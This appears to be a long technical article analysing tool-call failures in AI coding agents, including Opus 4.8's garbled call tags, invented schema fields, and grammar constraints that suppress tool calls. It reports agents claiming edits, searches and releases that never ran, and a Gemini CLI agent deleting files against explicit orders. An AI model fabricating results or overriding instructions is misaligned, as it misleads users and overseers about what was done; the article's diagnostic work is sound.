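In the last week of May 2026, Anthropic made Claude Opus 4.8 the default model on several plans of Claude Code, its coding harness (Anthropic, 2026). Within days, some users found that tool calls had stopped running. The model printed the calls as text in the chat, left the files unchanged, and continued as if it had done the work.

### A stray word where the tag should be

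*Claude Code (Opus 4.8) Silently Corrupts All Tool Calls*, by the developer edhiblemeer, gives one of the fullest descriptions. After several sessions had run for hours in a Japanese-language environment, every tool call broke. An unrelated word, "count" or "court", replaced the tag that opens a call, and the arguments appeared in the chat with file names in the middle of the text. In the plain-word format used earlier, the call would open with `count edit_file`, and the parser would miss it just as it missed `START_CALL`. The tools were available, and Claude Code's status display still listed the external tool servers as connected.

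edhiblemeer matched these symptoms to issue 63875 in the public tracker where users report Claude Code bugs. *Claude Opus 4.8がnerfされた可能性の検証v2*, a Japanese survey of such reports up to mid-June 2026, lists four more with the same stray words:

| Issue | Date (2026) | What the user reported |
|---|---|---|
| 66888 | 10 June | The tag became "court", "count" or "call", and raw markup appeared in the chat |
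| 68156 | 13 June | "court" and bare call markup appeared in place of a structured call |
| 69237 | 18 June | "court" appeared, and the later tags lacked their usual prefix, in a very large context with several screenshots |
| 69258 | 18 June | "count" and a shell command appeared as ordinary text, and the command did not run |

With so many reports of the same odd words, the cause is unlikely to be a fault in one person's setup. But the reports come from people who chose to complain, so they don't measure how often the fault occurred.

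Other tracker issues about broken calls describe different symptoms. Issue 62123 is about calls that Claude Code couldn't parse, and *Cluster 12 Tool Call Parsing Diagnostic* (2026), a troubleshooting page published the day after Opus 4.8 came out, assigns it to the previous model, Opus 4.7. Issue 63604, as The Prompt Shelf (2026) describes it, is about arguments in broken JSON, with unterminated strings and missing braces. (The Prompt Shelf links its issue numbers to the wrong repository, so its account is only a lead.)

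The fault probably arose while the model was generating the call, from its weights, its context or the way the serving stack chose tokens. In issue 69237 the later tags were also missing a prefix, and issues 68156 and 69258 describe similarly bare markup. If a detokeniser had turned one token into the wrong word, the later tags would have been intact, whereas a model that has already generated a wrong opening tends to continue in a format that fits it. The variety of stray words also counts against a fixed error in the table that maps tokens to text. Token scores would show whether the correct tag scored just below "count" or far below it, but these accounts don't include any.

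The printed arguments, such as a file name or a shell command, are evidence that the model had selected an action. But none of these accounts describes anyone running a printed command by hand, so they don't establish that the action was correct.

### Long sessions, Japanese text and Windows

edhiblemeer names four conditions for the fault: Opus 4.8, Windows, a long session, and Japanese or other non-English characters in the arguments. One developer's sessions can't separate these conditions, because they occurred together.

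Long sessions have the most support from other reports. Issue 69237 involved a very large context, and an earlier issue on Opus 4.7 described errors that accumulated as a session grew. The evidence for Windows is mainly a label on issue 63875, which records where the problem was reported but not whether it also occurs on other platforms.

The evidence for Japanese text is weaker still. edhiblemeer noticed that almost no Japanese users had commented on the English-language issue, and inferred that they were under-reporting the fault. But there would also be few comments from them if Japanese text made no difference. ACE Blog's *Fixing "The model's tool call could not be parsed" in Claude Code* claims that a related error hit users in Japan especially hard, but gives no counts. Japanese also tends to use more tokens than English for the same content, so it could raise the risk just by making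 the context longer. A fair test would run the same tasks on one machine with Japanese and English arguments, in contexts of equal token length.

Some data link the failures to the model version. The user who filed issue 64774 searched local session logs for tool calls that Claude Code couldn't parse. According to the Japanese survey, there were 148 in about 9,805 Opus 4.8 turns, or 1.5 percent, and none on Opus 4.7 or Sonnet 4.6. The survey doesn't give the number of turns on the other two models, so it's unclear how strong the evidence from the zeros is. At a true rate of 1.5 percent, a sample of 200 turns would contain no failures about 5 percent of the time, while a sample of 2,000 would almost always contain at least one.

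The failures in that count may also have clustered. In issue 68352, another user reported 128 malformed retries in a single session, nearly as many as the 148 in all the logs behind issue 64774. A rate per turn doesn't show whether every session carried a small risk or a few sessions broke completely.

Opus 4.7 also had tool-call parsing failures, though the stray-word form may have been new in Opus 4.8. *Cluster 12 Tool Call Parsing Diagnostic* groups five issues on Opus 4.7, and edhiblemeer mentions a similar 4.7 bug that Anthropic had closed as fixed.

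The Japanese survey also considers whether Opus 4.8 got worse after 12 June, when Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models and many of their users had to look for a replacement. Extra load could have made some problems worse, but it can't have started this one, because issue 66888 described the stray words two days before the suspension.

### How a broken call became the pattern for the next one

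The fault didn't clear by itself in edhiblemeer's sessions. Once Claude Code had saved a broken call as part of the model's reply, the chat template included it in every later context. The broken call looked like an example of the model's own style, so the model copied it as it would any other recent pattern.

The printed commands left a more misleading record than ordinary failed calls do. In Gumaan's experiments on small models, an error message followed each failed call, and the models still became more likely to repeat the call. Here no error followed, and the model often wrote next that the edit or command had succeeded, which made the broken format look like one that worked.

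Claude Code has several commands that change what the model reads next, and edhiblemeer's experience with them fits this explanation:

| Command | What the model reads next | Effect that edhiblemeer reports |
|---|---|---|
| `/rewind` | The conversation up to a point before the first broken call | Calls work again |
| `/compact` | A summary in place of the conversation | Calls work again |
| `--continue` | The saved conversation, including the broken calls | The problem gets worse |
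| `/clear` | A new, empty conversation | Helps when the milder steps fail |

The working remedies all remove the broken text, while the harmful one, `--continue`, restores it. But the working remedies also shorten the context, and `--continue` restores its full length, so the table doesn't show whether the model is imitating the broken calls or having trouble with a long context. An engineer could test this by replacing each broken call in a saved conversation with a correct one of about the same length. If the next call then parsed, the broken examples would be the cause.

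The weights matter as well. The user who filed issue 69237 reported that switching to Sonnet 4.6 solved the problem. If that user kept the same conversation, Sonnet 4.6 had the same broken examples in its context and didn't copy them.

A summary can remove the stray word but keep the false statement that an edit succeeded. The next calls may then work while the model builds on an edit that was never made. The user needs to check which files actually changed after any of these steps, except a complete rewind to a point before the damage.

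Other faults with similar symptoms have different remedies. *Cluster 12 Tool Call Parsing Diagnostic* recommends a new session when broken examples have accumulated, and shorter arguments when an old-style closing tag appears inside a long call. It also describes a false alarm, in which the tool ran correctly but Claude Code reported a parsing failure. A user who then retries may run the same command twice.

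### A response that announced a tool call and contained none

In a related error that users could see, Claude Code stopped with the message "The model's tool call could not be parsed (retry also failed)", usually after a long period of reasoning. ACE Blog investigated one case by placing a proxy between Claude Code and Anthropic's servers. The proxy saved each response and passed it on unchanged.

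The captured response contained a reasoning block that arrived in 31 pieces, followed by the stop reason "tool_use" and a normal end to the message. It had no tool call. The connection hadn't broken, because the final event arrived intact. The usage record attached to the response gave these figures:

| Quantity | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Total output | 3,165 |
| Reasoning | 3,120 |
| Output other than reasoning | 45 |
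| Input (new and cached) | 49,097 |

ACE Blog concludes that the reasoning had used up so much of the output budget that a tool call no longer fit. On this account, the model had only 45 tokens left when it decided to call a tool. The post estimates that the wrapper around even a minimal call takes 30 to 40 tokens, before any arguments.

The figures don't support that conclusion. The 45 is the total output minus the reasoning, so it counts tokens the model had already generated, not tokens it had left. The number left would be the limit Claude Code had set for the response minus the total output. ACE Blog doesn't report that limit, though Claude Code sends it with each request and the same proxy could have recorded it.

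The stop reason also suggests that the response did not run out of tokens, since it was "tool_use" and a response that reaches its limit is labeled "max_tokens". A response cut off in the middle of a call should also contain the beginning of that call, but the recording shows no tool block opening.

A response of 3,165 tokens isn't large for Opus 4.8. *Two unrelated Claude Code Opus 4.8 failures hit the same week* (Yurukusa, 2026) describes a turn that produced 46,433 output tokens at medium effort and ended normally. That user's settings may have differed, but Claude Code can evidently allow far more output. ACE Blog's context wasn't full either, since the input and output together came to 52,262 tokens, about 5 percent of its one-million-token context window.

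A malformed call that the server discarded would explain more of the record. The model would have finished reasoning and written a short call, using most or all of the 45 tokens. The server would have recognised enough of it to set the stop reason to "tool_use" but not enough to build a valid call, and would have returned neither the call nor its raw text. The 45 tokens would then appear in the usage count but not in the response, which matches the recording.

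This is still an inference. Some of the 45 tokens could be control tokens, such as those that end the reasoning. The model may also have written the call inside its reasoning, and the server may have lost it when separating the two, a possibility that *Cluster 12 Tool Call Parsing Diagnostic* raises for a similar fault on Opus 4.7. The raw tokens would show which explanation is correct, but the public interface had already removed or converted them before the proxy received the response.

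ACE Blog's author switched off the setting that makes the model reason on every turn, reran the same long tasks at high effort, and didn't see the error return. This doesn't show which explanation is right, because less reasoning would help if the budget had run out, if long reasoning made the model more likely to produce a malformed call afterward, or if the server handled calls badly after a reasoning block.

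The link with the stray words is equally uncertain. The two symptoms could both come from a tendency to write bad tags. The server passes the text to the chat if it doesn't recognise a call at all, but if it recognises only part of one, it drops the text and reports a call that isn't there. No published recording shows both results from the same damaged tokens.

### What Claude Code detects

Claude Code now checks specifically for the second symptom. According to Anthropic's error reference, it detects a response that introduces a tool call but contains none, and prompts the model for the missing call up to two times. If both retries fail in the same way, the user sees the parsing error and the turn ends. Versions before 2.1.307 retried only once.

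The check tests whether the response's stop reason matches its content, without judging what the model was trying to do. It also makes a silent failure visible, because without it the harness could have ended the turn with nothing to run or display.

Adding retries helps less than it would if each attempt failed independently. At the 1.5 percent failure rate in issue 64774, the first attempt and one retry would then both fail about once in 4,400 turns, and the first attempt and two retries would all fail about once in 290,000. Yet ACE Blog describes a long task in which the retry kept failing. Failures in the same conversation are evidently related, since the retry still contains nearly all of the context that led to the first failure.

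The documented check can't catch the stray words if the server labels those responses as normal finishes, which seems likely because they reach the chat without an error. Such a response contains text, and its stop reason doesn't indicate a tool call, so the check finds no mismatch. A harness could search the text for fragments of call markup, but it would also flag legitimate answers that explain how tool calls work. It could reduce these false alarms by searching only for the names of tools it had offered the model, followed by their required fields.

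Other products have the same gap. In *Built-in GLM 5.2 intermittently prints raw tool-call markup*, a user of the code editor Cursor reports that file reads and shell commands from the model GLM 5.2 sometimes appeared in the chat instead of running. The printed calls look complete, with opening and closing tags around the tool names and arguments, so a fault in Cursor's parser is more plausible here than in the Opus 4.8 case, where the opening tag was wrong. The user asked Cursor to show an error whenever it couldn't execute a call, which would be useful whichever component was at fault.

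Claude Code handles failures partway through a response more cautiously. If the connection drops after the model has completed a tool call, the harness keeps that call, runs it and continues from the result. It doesn't request the whole response again because, according to Anthropic, that could run the same calls twice. A response that contains no call is safer to retry, provided the harness has correctly detected that nothing ran.

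Anthropic did not give a cause or identify a model in its entry on the missing calls. By 12 June, Yurukusa had found no announcement of a fix, and users were still reporting invented tool results on the latest build, version 2.1.173. Anthropic added the second retry after that, which suggests that some models were still producing empty tool responses but doesn't show which ones. The stray-word reports described here predate the release of Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, so they provide no evidence about either model.

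On 30 October 2026, Anthropic (2026) deprecated the fast mode of Opus 4.8 and recommended Opus 5.5 to users who wanted to keep the extra speed. The standard version of Opus 4.8 remained available.

### Results for commands that never ran

A command printed in the chat does little damage if the user notices it. The larger risk is that the model carries on without noticing the failure. edhiblemeer found that it continued as if every call had succeeded, so only a person watching the session could catch the problem.

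This outcome is likely because a result follows a tool call in nearly every example the model has seen. When the harness doesn't recognise a call, no result arrives, but the model can still generate the kind of text that would normally come next. After a test command, that text is often a report that the tests passed.

Users also reported invented results with no sign of a damaged tag. Yurukusa describes a flight search in which Opus 4.8 gave a price of $891 per person before the search had returned anything. The actual result was about $645. (Yurukusa calls the invented price roughly double, but it was 38 percent too high.) In a case from 10 June, the model claimed to have run a tool, but the user found no tool call in the raw session log. A report two days later described a GitHub release and several file edits that the model claimed to have made, again with no matching calls in the log.

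These cases need different explanations. In the flight search, a real call was in progress and the model didn't wait for its result. The log from 10 June contains no call, so it doesn't show whether the model wrote a malformed call that the server dropped or claimed an action it had never tried to take. Only the malformed call would be an output fault. Issue 67847, which describes whole tool executions invented inside the model's reasoning, looks more like a false claim.

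Cancelled calls are another trigger. Claude Code can run several calls from one response in parallel, and when one fails it may cancel the others. *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (2026) links this behaviour to reports in which the model received empty or cancelled results and filled them in with plausible ones. In issue 63538, the model also invented an instruction from the user. The page's author sells a handbook on false claims of completed work, and so benefits if the problem seems common, but an engineer can easily test the mechanism by cancelling one of several parallel calls and comparing the model's next statement with the log.

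An invented result can do more damage than the missing action. Suppose the agent reports that it raised a timeout to 60 seconds, but the edit never ran, and it then sees the same timeout error again. Given its context, it would naturally conclude that 60 seconds was still too short. It may then raise the value further or rewrite the network code, which would be reasonable if the first edit had taken effect. A reader who sees only these later steps could easily mistake the problem for poor reasoning about the program.

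A harness can lead a model to make such false reports even when no tags are damaged. For example, a customer-service system might record each completed action as a line of ordinary text in the assistant's reply, such as "Tool called: refund_order", followed by a confirmation to the customer. After many such exchanges, the context repeatedly shows a refund request followed by that line and a confirmation. The model can reproduce this pattern as text without calling the tool, so the customer sees what looks like an official record of a refund that no program has issued.

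Opus 4.8 copied a broken version of a real command, whereas the model in the refund example would copy the evidence that a command had run. That is harder to spot because nothing on the screen looks malformed. Training on saved conversations could make the behavior permanent if the developers left those lines in the text the model is trained to produce.

Developers of such a system can avoid this by keeping the record of actions outside the text the model writes. The harness should create the record only after the tool returns, store it as a tool result with its own identifier, and display a confirmation only when that identifier exists. In systems that already mix the two, developers can find false reports by checking each action the assistant claims in its replies against the execution log.

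Users of Claude Code can make the same check by hand. *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* recommends reading the file separately after a reported edit, or rerunning a command that the model reports as successful. The new result has to come from the tool, because the model may simply repeat its claim if asked whether the first call worked.

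## Correct file edits rejected for invented fields, and what grammar constraints repair and break

Some of Opus 4.8's tool calls have failed even though the tags were intact and the edit was correct. Unlike the commands that the model printed in the chat, these calls reached the harness, which rejected them because the model had added a field that the tool doesn't have.

### A correct edit with one field too many

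The developer Armin Ronacher (2026), in *Better Models*, traced the problem in Pi, a coding harness. Pi's edit tool takes a file path and a list of replacements, each with two fields, `oldText` and `newText`. Applied to the timeout example, a failing call would look like this:

```
{
  "path": "settings.py",
  "edits": [
    {
      "oldText": "timeout = 30",
      "newText": "timeout = 60",
      "requireUnique": true
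    }
  ]
}
```

The tool's schema, which lists the fields a call may contain, has no `requireUnique`, so Pi returns an error and prompts the model to try again. Other invented fields included `matchCase`, `in_file`, `notes`, `cost` and `oldText2`. In the invalid calls that Ronacher inspected, the old and new text were correct to the byte, which is good evidence that the model had worked out the right edit.

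Pi reports the failure, but a harness that discards unknown fields would hide it. Discarding them is usually harmless, but `requireUnique` seems to mean that the edit should be made only if the old text occurs once in the file. A harness that drops the field and changes the first match could edit the wrong line.

Ronacher gives these failure rates for Opus 4.8:

| Condition | Calls with invented fields |
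|---|---|
| A fresh prompt asking for an edit | None |
| Continuing one user's saved session | About 20% |
| Continuing it with the reasoning blocks removed from the history | About half as many |
| Strict mode switched on | None |

Ronacher could reproduce the fault only with transcripts from one other user, and he doesn't say how many runs he made. If the true failure rate were 20 percent, ten runs would all succeed by chance about 11 percent of the time, and twenty runs about 1 percent. Reliably distinguishing a 10 percent rate from a 20 percent rate takes around 200 runs per condition. The fault clearly exists, but the results only suggest that removing the reasoning blocks affects it. Sonnet 5 also invented fields and older Anthropic models did not, though Ronacher gives no rates for them.

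### The forgiving-harness hypothesis

Ronacher suspects a side effect of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and whatever led to success is strengthened. He thinks Anthropic now trains its models inside Claude Code or something very like it. Claude Code's source is closed, but he examined the client's compressed code and found that it tolerates many mistakes. It accepts alternative names for parameters, converts values of the wrong type, repairs broken Unicode and silently removes unknown fields.

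Let $a$ be a correct call and $a'$ the same call with an invented field. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, the change in a call's probability depends on $R - b$, where $R$ is the reward for the whole attempt and $b$ is the average reward. If the harness removes the extra field, both attempts end the same way and $R(a) = R(a')$, so training does not favor the correct call. If the harness rejects $a'$, training favors $a$ only if the rejection lowers the reward. When the model tries again, succeeds and receives the full reward, training still discourages invented fields only weakly.

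Tolerance would explain why the habit of inventing fields survives, but not where it comes from. Ronacher points to a possible source in Claude Code's own edit tool, which takes a file path, an old string, a new string and an optional flag for replacing every occurrence. A model trained on this tool may have learned that another field can follow the new text. Pi's tool has no such field, so the model makes up a plausible name each time.

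The value of `newText` may be several hundred tokens long. After its closing quotation mark, the model should write a closing brace to end the entry. If it writes a comma instead, valid JSON requires another field, because a comma can't come directly before a closing brace. Ronacher suspects that Anthropic's servers enforce basic JSON syntax even outside strict mode. If so, a model that writes the wrong comma can't close the entry without inventing a field.

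Two observations fit this account. The fault appeared in newer models, whereas Opus 4.5 adapted very well to unfamiliar edit tools when it launched. The invented names also vary, as one would expect if the model were filling a slot it had learned no name for.

OpenAI's Codex models showed no such fault in Ronacher's tests, which covered every available version except 5.6. Willison (2026), in *Better Models*, a comment on Ronacher's post, notes that OpenAI also trains its models on its own edit tool, `apply_patch`. Training on a particular edit tool is therefore probably not enough to cause the fault. The tolerant harness could be the additional cause, but so could any other difference between the two companies' models.

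### Other explanations, and how to test them

The repair code in Claude Code is weaker evidence than it seems that tolerating invented fields leads models to produce them. Engineers write such code because models already make mistakes, so the invented fields may have come first.

The model may instead have copied extra fields from earlier calls, if the saved session already contained any. The field names changed, which makes exact copying less likely, but a model can copy the pattern of adding a field without copying its name. Removing the reasoning blocks also shortened the context, which alone may explain the lower failure rate.

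The tool may also be hard to use, since the model has to write long escaped strings inside a list of objects. pi-mono's *Changelog*, the release history of Pi's code, records an earlier problem of this kind. The edit tool had accepted both a single replacement and a list, and its developers kept only the list to reduce invalid calls, so the shape of a schema evidently matters. But difficulty alone doesn't explain why newer models did worse than older ones on the same schema.

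A decisive experiment would train two copies of one model on the same coding tasks. One copy's harness would delete unknown fields, and the other's would reject them and lower the reward. Both copies would then continue the same saved sessions with Pi's tool. If only the copy trained with the tolerant harness invented fields, Ronacher would be right about the cause. Only Anthropic can run this on Claude, but other researchers could try it on an open-weights model.

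Pi's developers could test this without training a model by adding a real optional flag for replacing every occurrence, then rerunning the sessions that failed. If the model has been inventing fields because it expects an optional one, it should use the new flag, and the made-up names should become rare. If they don't, the long strings or the session history would be more likely causes.

### Malformed calls from Gemini

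Google's Gemini models also produce broken tool calls, though the evidence is anecdotal reports from users. The API marks these responses with the stop reason MALFORMED_FUNCTION_CALL, so a harness can detect them by checking the stop reason.

One developer described a test for this error in a forum thread, *MALFORMED_FUNCTION_CALL finish reason happens too frequently with vertex AI*. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed in 6 of 7 runs through Google's Vertex AI service, but in only about 1 in 10 through Google's other developer interface. The prompt deliberately told the model to call a weather tool when the request defined only a tool named `think`, so no valid call could have obeyed it. The failure rates therefore don't apply to ordinary use. The difference between the services is more informative because the model and prompt were the same, though the counts are small and one is an estimate.

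Another developer in the thread found that Gemini often wrote Python code where the interface expected JSON, especially when the arguments contained long strings or lists of objects, both of which appear in the arguments to Pi's edit tool. A third developer claimed that telling the model to escape its strings properly cut the error rate from about 15 percent to about 2 percent, in a post that also promotes the developer's own repair library.

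Developers in the thread also complain that Google's server doesn't return the malformed call. At least one of Google's programming libraries returned an empty error message. Without the raw text, the developers can't check, as Ronacher did, whether the payload was correct.

A user's *Incident Report* on Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, describes the agent leaving required arguments out of tool calls after listing them correctly. The user had made it write a checklist of these arguments before each call. In one example, it wrote the checklist and then called the shell tool with an empty object. After the validation error, the agent acknowledged the mistake, planned a fix and made the same mistake again.

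If this account is accurate, the right arguments were in the reasoning text but missing from the payload. However, the user supplies no raw output, and a parser fault like the one Red Hat describes could also have emptied the arguments after the model wrote them. In the same session, the agent skipped commits that the user had required and archived or deleted source files against explicit orders, which look more like ordinary failures to follow instructions.

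### How a grammar removes a token

Constrained decoding can prevent both invented and missing fields. Before generation starts, the serving software compiles the schema into a finite-state machine, a set of states, each with rules for which tokens may come next. In Pi's tool, the state just after the closing quotation mark of `newText` allows the model to end the entry but not to write a comma, because the schema allows no further field there.

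The software replaces the logit of each forbidden token with $-\infty$, and since $\exp(-\infty) = 0$, that token's probability becomes zero. The remaining tokens share the whole probability in their original proportions. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write the rule in a form equivalent to this:

$$p'_i = \begin{cases} p_i / Z & \text{if token } i \text{ is permitted} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

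Here $Z$ is the sum of the original probabilities of all permitted tokens. Suppose the model gives the closing brace a probability of 0.8 and the forbidden comma 0.2. Then $Z = 0.8$, the brace rises to $0.8/0.8 = 1$, and the invented field can't begin. The software then moves to the next state and repeats the process.

According to Anthropic's *Strict tool use*, strict mode constrains sampling in this way to guarantee that the tool's name is valid and its input matches the schema. For instance, a booking tool that needs a whole number of passengers will receive 2 rather than "two". The number can still be wrong, such as 2 for a family of three.

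Anthropic's *Structured outputs* lists cases in which a response may not match the schema. A response that reaches the token limit may be incomplete, and a refusal may not follow the schema, but the stop reason indicates when either has happened. When a schema offers a fixed list of values, the model may also return one with different capitalization, such as "Conversation Topic 3" for "Conversation topic 3". That response finishes normally with no error, so software that requires an exact match would fail to recognise a correct choice.

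Strict mode also has limits on complexity. A request may contain at most 20 strict tools, 24 optional parameters across all strict schemas, and 16 parameters that accept several types. Anthropic says each optional parameter roughly doubles part of the grammar. Compilation stops after 180 seconds. Ronacher presumes that these limits are why Claude Code doesn't use strict mode. Anthropic advises reserving it for tools where a violation would cause real trouble, and a tool that edits files is an obvious candidate.

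A grammar can just as easily remove the right token. Suppose a developer has asked for a final answer in JSON, and the model needs to search the web first. With invented numbers, the first step might look like this:

| Possible first token | Model's probability | Permitted by the JSON grammar | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening tag of a tool call | 0.90 | No | 0 |
| `{` | 0.06 | Yes | 0.60 |
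| `{"` | 0.03 | Yes | 0.30 |
| Line break | 0.01 | Yes | 0.10 |

Here $Z = 0.10$, so each permitted token becomes ten times as likely. The model starts writing an answer without searching first. Raising the temperature can't bring the tag back, because $-\infty$ divided by any positive number is still $-\infty$. Nothing in the finished text shows that a tool call had been more likely. A server could record $Z$, though, and a value this low at the start of a reply would be a useful warning.

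### Tool calls suppressed by a JSON schema

Li, Zhang and Lv encountered this problem in a working agent for analysing trade inquiries (*Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, 2026). They then tested six open-weight models with 20 to 397 billion parameters and one closed model, GPT-5.4-mini. The main task was to analyse an order for 2,000 reels of LED lighting. The model had to search the web for the buyer's background and a knowledge base for product standards.

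Each model ran under three conditions: tools without a schema, a schema without tools, and both together. The prompt and the definitions of the tools and schema stayed the same.

| Model | Runs with a tool call, tools only | Runs with a tool call, tools and schema | Runs with valid JSON, schema only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, served with SGLang | 100% | 0% | 100% |
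| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, served with vLLM | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Each percentage comes from only five runs, all on the same prompt. A model that called tools in 40 percent of runs would have about an 8 percent chance of making no calls in five runs. The evidence is much stronger for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, because Li and colleagues saw no tool calls in more than 200 further queries about different companies and markets.

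They also tried to restore the calls. Schemas with three or fewer fields had the same effect as schemas with more than twenty. Orders in the prompt, an interface setting that requires a tool call, and further training on as many as 6,000 examples all failed to help. These failures are what one would expect if the software deletes the tool-call token after the model has scored it, since prompts and training can change only the token's logit, which the software then sets to $-\infty$. They would be surprising if the models were merely reluctant to use tools.

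Li and colleagues confirmed this by following a request through SGLang, an open-source serving program, where a component called xgrammar compiled the JSON schema and masked the tokens. Qwen's tool calls open with an angle bracket, which the grammar didn't permit in any of the three states they inspected. Their conclusion that it is forbidden in every state is too strong, because a JSON string may contain an angle bracket. However, a tag inside a string would be part of the answer and wouldn't properly start a tool call.

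This trace supports a clearer account of the cause than the paper gives. At one point the paper attributes the effect mainly to the models' behaviour, because the effect also appeared in vLLM. But the appendix shows that both serving programs used xgrammar, so they could easily share the fault. Li and colleagues also hypothesise that models prioritise a schema over actions. The mask explains the missing calls without that hypothesis, at least for Qwen. The same explanation is likely but unproven for Nemotron and GPT-OSS, whose tool-call formats the team didn't trace.

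In some outputs, the model set a field to `need_search: true` but made no search, which suggests that it had recognised the need for a tool. Other responses were more misleading. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B put "Simulated Web Search Results" in the field for the buyer's background, while GPT-OSS-20B returned valid JSON with empty lists. A program that checks only the format would accept all three. An invented company profile without a label such as "Simulated" is the most dangerous version, because the reader cannot tell from it that the search never happened.

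### Calling tools before applying the schema

Li and colleagues' proposed remedy is to separate tool use from schema-constrained output. In the first pass, the model has its tools and no schema, so it can search freely. The harness collects the results, then disables the tools, applies the schema and prompts the model for a final answer.

In their agent, this raised the share of sessions with a tool call from 0 to 100 percent, while valid JSON stayed at 100 percent. Each session made between five and eight tool calls. The recovery isn't surprising, because the first pass recreates the condition in which every model had already called its tools. The paper doesn't report how many sessions this test used, but its scripts default to five rounds. A session counted as successful if the model called a tool and returned valid JSON, so the 100 percent doesn't show that the analyses were correct.

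The second pass requires an extra model call, which processes the collected results again. A better-designed grammar can make that pass unnecessary by allowing a reply to start with either a tool call or the JSON answer. In the example above, the tool-call tag would then keep its probability of 0.90.

Anthropic's interface accepts a JSON schema and strict tools in the same request. The grammar for the final answer doesn't apply to tool calls or reasoning, and its state resets between these parts of a response. GPT-5.4-mini may have kept calling tools because OpenAI handles the grammar similarly, but Li and colleagues couldn't inspect OpenAI's server.

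A tool-call format can make this separation easier. Ronacher explains that OpenAI's gpt-oss models learn a format in which the model marks where a call's JSON arguments begin, so a server can switch on the grammar there. GPT-OSS-20B still made no calls in the combined test. The marker doesn't help if the server has already applied a grammar that keeps the model from producing the marker.

### Do format constraints harm reasoning?

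A schema can also cause a model to give a wrong answer in a valid format. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that small models are especially vulnerable because they may need to write down intermediate steps, and a rigid schema forces those steps into fields designed for software.

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) measured the effect of asking for a format separately from the effect of enforcing it. They gave ten models problems in mathematics, science and logic, along with writing tasks, and compared free text with JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. In six open models, asking for a format lowered accuracy on the reasoning problems by an average of 3.9 percentage points. Enforcing the format with a grammar lowered it by a further 1.6 points.

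Some individual effects were larger than the averages. In mathematics with JSON, Qwen3-8B lost 9.1 points when the researchers only requested the format and 15.6 when they enforced it. SmolLM3-3B lost 11.9 and 22.8 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, both closed models, lost almost nothing on average or improved slightly. GPT-5.4-nano also did well with JSON, but requesting XML lowered its mathematics score by 2.7 points and enforcing it lowered the score by 59.4.

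*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that enforcement caused most of the accuracy loss in its own tests. Enforcement lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b (a noisy estimate), and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. Requesting JSON changed accuracy by anything from a loss of 5.7 points to a gain of 3.4. Lee and colleagues didn't test a Llama model, so the two results don't contradict each other. Together they suggest that the loss depends heavily on the model. An early result in *Inference for Reasoning Models* also made Qwen look far worse than it was because the test had cut off its reasoning, which was an output fault in the experiment itself.

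Nguyen and colleagues argue that constraints don't harm accuracy when the comparison is fair. They hold the prompt and the reasoning text fixed and constrain only the final answer. If $P(Y^*)$ is the probability of the correct answer $Y^*$ without constraints, and $Z_t$ is the permitted share of the probability at step $t$ of that answer, then the probability with constraints is

$$P_C(Y^*) = \frac{P(Y^*)}{\prod_t Z_t}$$

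Every $Z_t$ is at most 1, so the result can't be smaller than $P(Y^*)$. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.60 and the product of the $Z_t$ values is 0.80, the constraint raises that probability to 0.60/0.80 = 0.75.

The proof holds only if the grammar permits the correct answer. If the correct next output is a tool call and the grammar allows only JSON, the grammar reduces the probability of that call to zero. The proof also doesn't cover constraints on the reasoning itself, which Nguyen and colleagues accept can help or hurt.

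The paper's experiments on eleven open models are consistent with the proof. One task was to join the last letters of several names. With the reasoning text held fixed, constraining the answer raised accuracy on this task from 69.4 to 72.4 percent for Qwen3-8B and from 86.8 to 89.9 percent for Qwen3.5-9B.

Part of the disagreement with Lee and colleagues comes from the scoring. Nguyen and colleagues count a correct answer as wrong if software can't extract it in the required format, so a constraint that repairs the format raises the score. Lee and colleagues try to recover the answer from a badly formatted response, because they want to measure the reasoning alone. A company that feeds answers straight into a database has good reason to prefer the first measure, while a researcher who wants to know whether the model solved the problem should prefer the second.

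The studies agree that it helps to let a model reason before any format applies. Lee and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy this way, either with a second pass for formatting or with a separate reasoning stage. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) combines reasoning and formatting in one response. The model reasons in free text until it produces a trigger token, and the software then switches on the grammar. This adds only 5 to 20 tokens. When the trigger came too early and cut the reasoning short, performance on the GSM8K arithmetic problems fell by more than 30 percent.

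The order of the fields matters for the same reason. Anthropic's interface writes all required fields before the optional ones, whatever their order in the schema. If a developer puts an optional explanation before a required answer, the model will write the answer first, so the explanation can't help the model reach it. Making both fields required keeps them in the intended order.

These experiments mostly used small or medium-sized models, so they give little guidance on the largest models of late 2026. For an edit tool like Pi's, the risk should be low because the model can finish its reasoning before the call begins, and the grammar leaves the contents of `oldText` and `newText` free. Ronacher had been wary of strict mode because it might affect quality, but this bug made him more favourable to it. He didn't report whether the edits were as good with strict mode on. To find out, someone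 would have to apply the edits from both settings and run the programs' tests.

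## Kimi K2: one set of weights, different tool-call reliability at different hosts

The Chinese company Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its language model Kimi K2, so many companies run the model and sell access to it. Engineers can therefore keep the weights and prompts fixed while changing the serving software, a test that nobody outside Anthropic can run on Claude. On Moonshot's own service, Kimi K2 made 1,286 tool calls across 4,000 test requests, and all of them were valid. When an engineer first ran the same test through vLLM, an open-source serving program, the model made 218 valid calls.

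### How Moonshot compares hosts

In *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025), Moonshot AI says that Kimi K2 performed inconsistently across hosts and that customers had no easy way to check. In response, it released a public test, *K2 Vendor Verifier*, which sends every host the same conversations and compares the responses with those from Moonshot's own service.

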